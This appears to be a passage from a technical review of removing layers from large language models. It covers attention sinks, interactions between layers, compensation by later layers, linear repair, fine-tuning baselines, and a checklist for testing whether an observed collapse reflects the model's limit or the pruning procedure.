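The main known role of massive activations is in attention. In each attention head, a token's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to that head. In many models, most of it goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink, and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the first layer's feed-forward update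 for the first token of Llama3-8B stopped the massive activations from forming and reduced the share of heads using that token as a sink from 85–100% to zero.

A single layer can produce these activations, so removing it could cause a sudden collapse. In Llama2-7B, they appear at layer 2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, where the normalisation and feed-forward part together enlarge the first token's state by a factor of several hundred. In other models, they build up more gradually. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found more than one stage in Qwen2-7B, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they also develop in models with only attention layers, where the peaks are smaller and accumulate over several layers.

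The removal sequences make this an unlikely cause of the first collapse in all three models. Llama3-8B kept layer 0, and Llama2-7B kept all of its first ten layers. Qwen3-4B lost layer 7 only at the fourteenth removal, after it had collapsed. If *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* counts layers from 1, the relevant layer is number 6 in the removal list, and it was never removed. Losing layers 1 and 2 earlier could still have weakened the activations by changing the input to the layer that produces them.

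The pattern of errors also differs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* describes an experiment on a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B that blanked the first token's entire input to attention in the layers after the massive activations appear. MMLU accuracy fell from 53.8% to 27.7%, ARC-Challenge from 86.7% to 29.7% and PIQA from 80.3% to 49.4%. PIQA thus fell to chance along with the four-option tests, whereas removing layers 17 and 18 from Llama3-8B left PIQA accuracy at 77%.

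A researcher can check for this kind of failure without rerunning any questions, by using the saved states to measure the length of the first token's vector at every layer. If that vector stays hundreds of times longer than the other tokens' vectors in the last working model but not in the first collapsed one, the removal has probably destroyed the attention sink. The researcher can then restore the missing values as constants, as Sun and colleagues did with averages, and see whether the answers return.

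## Checking whether the result depends on the procedure

Iterative pruning tests one sequence of removals, and the procedure itself may have caused a collapse seen along the way. The greedy search may have missed a better set of layers, or skipping a layer may have done damage that replacing it with a simple substitute would avoid. If the study includes fine-tuning, that can also hide differences between pruned models or create new ones.

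### Testing every set of layers

The most direct check on a greedy search is to test every possible set of layers. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* reports an experiment that did this with neighbouring pairs of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 16 such pairs, so there are 8,008 ways to remove six of them, compared with about 226 million ways to remove twelve single layers. The researchers tested every set of up to six pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B, and up to four in Qwen3-14B. They also tested every set of up to three single layers in Qwen3-1.7B and found the same pattern. In total they tested about 53,000 sets, measuring the loss on 16 short passages of Wikipedia text.

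Removing even the best sets of layers considerably damaged text prediction. With six pairs (12 of 32 layers) removed, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of at least 84.2, compared with 13.7 for the intact model. Shi and colleagues classify the closely related Llama3-8B as collapsed with the same number of layers removed. A better search could not have avoided this damage unless it could remove one layer of a pair without the other. It might have reduced the damage to question answering, however. In 10 of 14 comparisons, the set with the lowest perplexity was also the most accurate, or within one standard error of it. In the other four, a different set was 2 to 7 points more accurate.

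### How much layers depend on each other

With results for every set, the researchers could calculate how much of the damage came from combinations of groups. Let c(i) be the rise in loss from removing group i, and c(i, j) the rise from removing groups i and j together. The interaction between the two is

μ(i, j) = c(i, j) − c(i) − c(j)

Suppose removing one layer raises the loss by 0.10, removing another raises it by 0.15, and removing both raises it by 0.40. The interaction is 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.15, so removing both layers does more damage than the sum of the separate removals. The damage would add up exactly if the interaction were zero, and the second removal would do less damage once the first layer was gone if it were negative.

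For a larger set S, the formula adds or subtracts the damage from every subset R:

μ(S) = sum over all R in S of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × c(R)

|S| and |R| are the numbers of groups in each set. With three groups, the formula takes the damage from removing all three, subtracts the damage from removing each pair, and adds back the damage from removing each single group. The result is the part of the damage that no single group or pair explains.

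Critical groups, each of which more than doubles perplexity when removed alone, made up five of 17 groups in Gemma-3-4B and three of 20 in Qwen3-14B, about as many as in the other two models. Interactions between critical groups were strongly negative, because removing one does so much damage that removing another adds little. None of the best removal sets included a critical group.

Interactions between the other groups were positive and weakened with distance, falling close to zero for groups more than about ten layers apart. When three groups were missing, interactions between pairs explained 52–76% of the departure from simple addition, and larger combinations explained the rest.

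The researchers tested several explanations for the extra damage. The only one with any support was that nearby layers do similar work. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, groups with more similar updates interacted more strongly, even after allowing for distance. The evidence was weak in Qwen3-14B and absent in Gemma-3-4B.

### What a greedy search misses

Removing neighbouring groups together does extra damage, so the best sets to remove were spread out. When four or more groups were removed, the best set always left two or three separate gaps. Removing the best single block of neighbouring groups gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than removing the best set of the same size.

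One-shot pruning tends to remove a nearly contiguous block, because the groups that do the least damage when removed alone are often neighbours. With four groups removed this way, perplexity was 33% above the lowest possible in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B. These differences are much larger than those that led Kim and colleagues to conclude that elaborate searches add little, although their conclusion rests mainly on accuracy.

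Greedy removal cannot undo a step, which is why it found the best set at only 13 of the 20 sizes. Swapping one removed group for one that was kept would have corrected some of the misses. But in Qwen3-14B with three or four groups removed, no single swap improved the greedy set, even though a better set existed. A search that tries only single swaps can therefore miss the best set.

### Later layers that compensate

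When removing a layer does little harm, later layers may have made up for its absence. McGrath and colleagues looked for this by comparing two measures of a sublayer's importance. The direct effect is what the sublayer's output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the output with the same sublayer's output on another prompt. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since replacing the output should also disrupt later layers. It was smaller for most prompts and sublayers. For example, if a sublayer directly adds 3 to a logit, and a later sublayer adds 2 more than usual when the first is removed, the logit falls by only 1.

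The model was never trained with missing layers, so it had not learned to compensate for them that way. In the examples, one later attention sublayer compensated, and the others hardly changed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models in several families, tested the models on ordinary training text, and found that they compensated for the missing heads. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly between prompts, and on some prompts the models overcorrected.

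Part of the compensation came from the final normalisation, which divides the state by its length. Suppose a state has 8 units in the direction of the right answer and 6 at right angles to it. Its length is 10, so normalisation gives the right answer 8/10 = 0.8. If one head supplied 2 of the 8 units, removing it leaves 6. Dividing by the old length would give 0.6, but the new length is about 8.5, so the result is 0.71. Normalisation has restored about half of the loss without any other part of the model changing what it does. Rushing and Nanda trace another part of the compensation to a small number of neurons that normally erase some of the head's signal and erase less when the head is removed.

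Both studies removed less than a whole layer. In the experiment with layer groups, the researchers removed an update and measured how much of it later layers restored. The amount restored hardly predicted which pairs would do extra damage (a correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.72 for distance), so this compensation probably doesn't explain the interactions between neighbours.

Researchers can check for compensation by recording each later layer's direct effect before and after removing a layer. If one of these effects grows sharply, the model was probably using the removed layer even though accuracy did not fall. Removing the compensating layer as well would test this.

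### Using a layer's average output

Instead of skipping a layer, a researcher can replace its update with the average update over many texts:

h_l = h_(l-1) + average of f_l

Replacing a layer's update with its average keeps the constant part of the update but removes anything that depends on the current question. If the model fails when it skips the layer but works with the average, it needed only the constant part of that layer's update for its answers.

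The first token should usually have its own average, because the massive activations described earlier appear at only one or two positions. A value of 2,600 at one position in a 500-token text adds only about 5 to the average over the whole text, so using that average at every position would remove the activation and could break attention.

An average output may also be a vector that no real text produces. McGrath and colleagues avoided this by replacing a sublayer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts. On average, this reduced the sublayer's direct effect to about zero, but results for individual prompts varied widely.

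In the earlier test, the interaction between neighbours was 0.55 when layer groups were replaced with their averages and 0.38 when they were skipped. An average measured in the intact model may no longer be suitable after several other layers are removed, so a researcher should measure it again after each removal.

### When a linear map can stand in for layers

Linear repair goes further by replacing a gap with a fitted matrix. Let m be the output of the feed-forward part just before the gap, and y the rest of the state at that point. Without repair, the next remaining layer receives y + m. With repair, it receives y + mT, where the matrix T minimises

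‖y + mT − h_b‖²

summed over many tokens. Here h_b is the state that the intact model has at the end of the gap. The fit also includes a small penalty on large entries in T. The matrix can usually be merged into the weights that produce m, so the repaired model is no larger than the pruned one.

The researchers repaired every set in their search except those that removed critical groups. The table compares perplexity for the largest sets they tested.

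| Model | Layers removed | Intact | Best set without repair | Same set, repaired | Best set with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

With repair, the best set of layers to remove changes from scattered layers to a single block, or to a block and one other gap. Repair uses one matrix for each gap, and that matrix can absorb much of the interaction among the layers inside the gap. With several gaps, the researchers fit each matrix as if the rest of the model were intact, which may be why repair made Qwen3-14B worse when the layers had been chosen without it. Conversely, removing the layers that a greedy search had chosen for repair, but leaving out the repair, raised perplexity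 about fourfold on average.

The set of layers a model seems to need therefore depends on what replaces the removed layers. If the model still answers correctly when layers are skipped, the remaining layers are enough for those questions. If it answers correctly when a linear map replaces the removed layers, it doesn't need their nonlinear steps for those questions, but it may still need information that those layers passed on or rearranged.

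Llama-3.1-8B's 62.3% on MMLU with twelve layers missing is an example of the second case. The researchers fitted the maps on Wikipedia text, so the maps can't have learned to answer MMLU questions. However, they used other MMLU questions to choose which layers to remove. With 15 of 40 layers removed and repaired, Qwen3-14B scored 53.3% when they chose the layers this way, but no more than 26.7% with any other way of choosing them. Even after linear repair, a failure is therefore weak evidence that the model needs all the missing layers. The search may have removed the wrong layers, or the map may fit the states well on average but lose a small difference that decides the answer.

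### Fine-tuning and random removal

Fine-tuning can replace much more than a linear map can, because the remaining layers can learn new computations. Random removal is a useful baseline because if random sets do as well as carefully chosen ones after training, the result is weak evidence of which layers the original model needed. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) reports that, in image classifiers, removing random parts of layers did about as well after fine-tuning as a careful choice.

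Hinostroza and colleagues made this comparison on Llama3-8B. They fine-tuned pruned models on the training questions of eight benchmarks and averaged the results for random removal over five seeds. In the table, guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The figure for random removal at 25% is calculated from their results on the individual benchmarks.

| Layers chosen by | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
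|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 60.5 | 42.2 | 12.2 |
| Block influence | 59.6 | 31.2 | 9.3 |
| Random | 44.9 | 20.5 | 9.4 |

Even after fine-tuning, removing a quarter of the layers at random gave worse results than choosing them carefully. Average accuracy was 62.7% with random removal, compared with 73.2% and 72.6% for the two careful methods. On MMLU, the figures were 34.6%, 61.6% and 58.8%. Hinostroza and colleagues describe random removal as competitive after fine-tuning, and it did come fairly close on some benchmarks. Fine-tuning almost removed the difference between the two scores used to choose layers at this size.

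Part of this gap probably comes from critical layers. If six of the 32 layers were critical, as the three critical groups in Llama-3.1-8B would suggest, about 85% of random sets of eight layers to remove would include at least one of them. Any sensible method keeps the critical layers, so beating a random baseline does not show that a method chose well among the rest. Some of the random results without fine-tuning also look unreliable. With half the layers removed, they averaged 39.4% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would be expected to score 50%.

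The fine-tuned models had also learned the tasks. With a quarter of the layers chosen by the accuracy score, the pruned model beat the original model without fine-tuning on six of eight benchmarks, scoring 89.3% against 82.0% on BoolQ. Hinostroza and colleagues used the test questions to choose the best of ten training epochs, which probably raises all the scores a little. Comparing the pruned model with a fine-tuned copy of the intact model would show how much of the gain came from learning the task.

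On some benchmarks, the choice of score mattered more than fine-tuning when half the layers were removed. On MMLU, the model pruned with the accuracy score reached 55.6% without fine-tuning, while the one pruned with block influence reached 23.0%, and 26.1% after fine-tuning. A collapse on MMLU under block influence can therefore come from the choice of score rather than a limit of the model. On ARC-Challenge, both models were close to chance without fine-tuning (28.7% and 25.3%), so pruning with the accuracy score did not produce a working set of layers either.

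Less training leaves more of the original differences. In *Multilingual Iterative Model Pruning*, Wibowo, Song and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and, after each removal, briefly trained the pruned model to imitate the intact one. They repeated the experiment with text in each of ten languages. The intact model averaged 59.0 on six multilingual benchmarks. With eight layers removed, the pruned model averaged 43.6 without training and 46.1 to 48.6 with it, depending on the language. Even training on text in the best language recovered only about a third of the loss. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences between languages may be partly noise.

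### The fine-tuned comparison with other methods

Shi and colleagues also report that, after fine-tuning, their iteratively pruned Llama3-8B did much better than models pruned with ShortGPT, SLEB or MKA, which merges layers. The next table compares their method with ShortGPT, which also uses block influence but removes the layers all at once. Figures are percentages, and the mean covers seven benchmarks.

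| Method | Layers removed | MMLU | ARC-Easy | PIQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT | 4 | 31.2 | 88.1 | 49.9 | 49.6 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| ShortGPT | 7 | 46.2 | 87.5 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| ShortGPT | 10 | 59.8 | 86.5 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 29.4 | 62.9 |
| Iterative | 4 | 58.8 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 83.8 |
| Iterative | 7 | 58.4 | 89.9 | 89.2 | 87.2 | 94.5 | 83.5 |
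| Iterative | 10 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 84.6 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the advantage to removing layers in small steps. However, the ShortGPT results seem to reflect failed training more than a poor choice of layers. Its MMLU accuracy almost doubles as the number of missing layers rises from four to ten. It scores at chance on PIQA and WinoGrande even with four layers missing, although it scores 88% on ARC-Easy.

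The other two methods show the same problem. All nine models from the three rival methods scored between 49.5% and 51.3% on WinoGrande, and seven of the nine were near chance on HellaSwag. Four scored exactly 49.57% on WinoGrande and a fifth scored 50.43%. These figures add up to 100%, as the earlier BoolQ scores did, so these five models probably also gave the same answer every time.

Results from Hinostroza and colleagues make it unlikely that the missing layers caused this. In the comparison described earlier, the same model scored above 70% on PIQA, WinoGrande and HellaSwag after they removed eight layers at once by block influence and did no further training. A version with layers removed one at a time reached 81.7%, 83.0% and 76.1% after fine-tuning.

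The two groups scored answers differently, which may explain some of the gap. Using their scoring method, Shi and colleagues measured less than 60% on WinoGrande even with only one layer removed, so fine-tuning started close to chance. They chose learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005 to keep training from failing, but a rate that works for one pruned model may not work for another. The comparison would be more informative if it included several seeds and learning rates for every method, and the scores before training. As it stands, it is weak evidence that removing layers one at a time preserves more of the model.

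### A short protocol of checks

These checks start from the last model that worked and the first one that collapsed. The compute requirements are for a 32-layer model that collapses with twelve layers missing.

1. Repeat the removal with at least three samples of calibration questions and on more than one benchmark. Use several random seeds for any fine-tuning, and report the range of points at which the model collapses.
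2. Remove each layer alone to find the critical ones, then test 20 random sets of twelve that avoid them. If all 20 fail, it is likely (at 95% confidence) that fewer than about 14% of such sets would work. If several pass, the collapse came from the choice of layers.
3. Exchange one missing layer for one that remains, and test every such swap. This takes 12 × 20 = 240 tests. One successful swap proves that twelve missing layers are not too many for these questions, but a failure of all 240 doesn't prove the opposite.
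4. Put each missing layer back on its own, which takes twelve tests. If almost any of them restores the answers, the number of missing layers is probably what matters. If only one does, the model depends on that layer when the other eleven are missing.
5. Run the removal again with a second score. After block influence, the accuracy score is the natural choice, because it measures the answers directly. If the second run gets well past twelve removals, the first collapse was not the model's limit.

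To claim that the model has lost the ability to answer, rather than only that it fails with layers skipped, researchers should also try replacing those layers with their average updates and with a linear map fitted on ordinary text.
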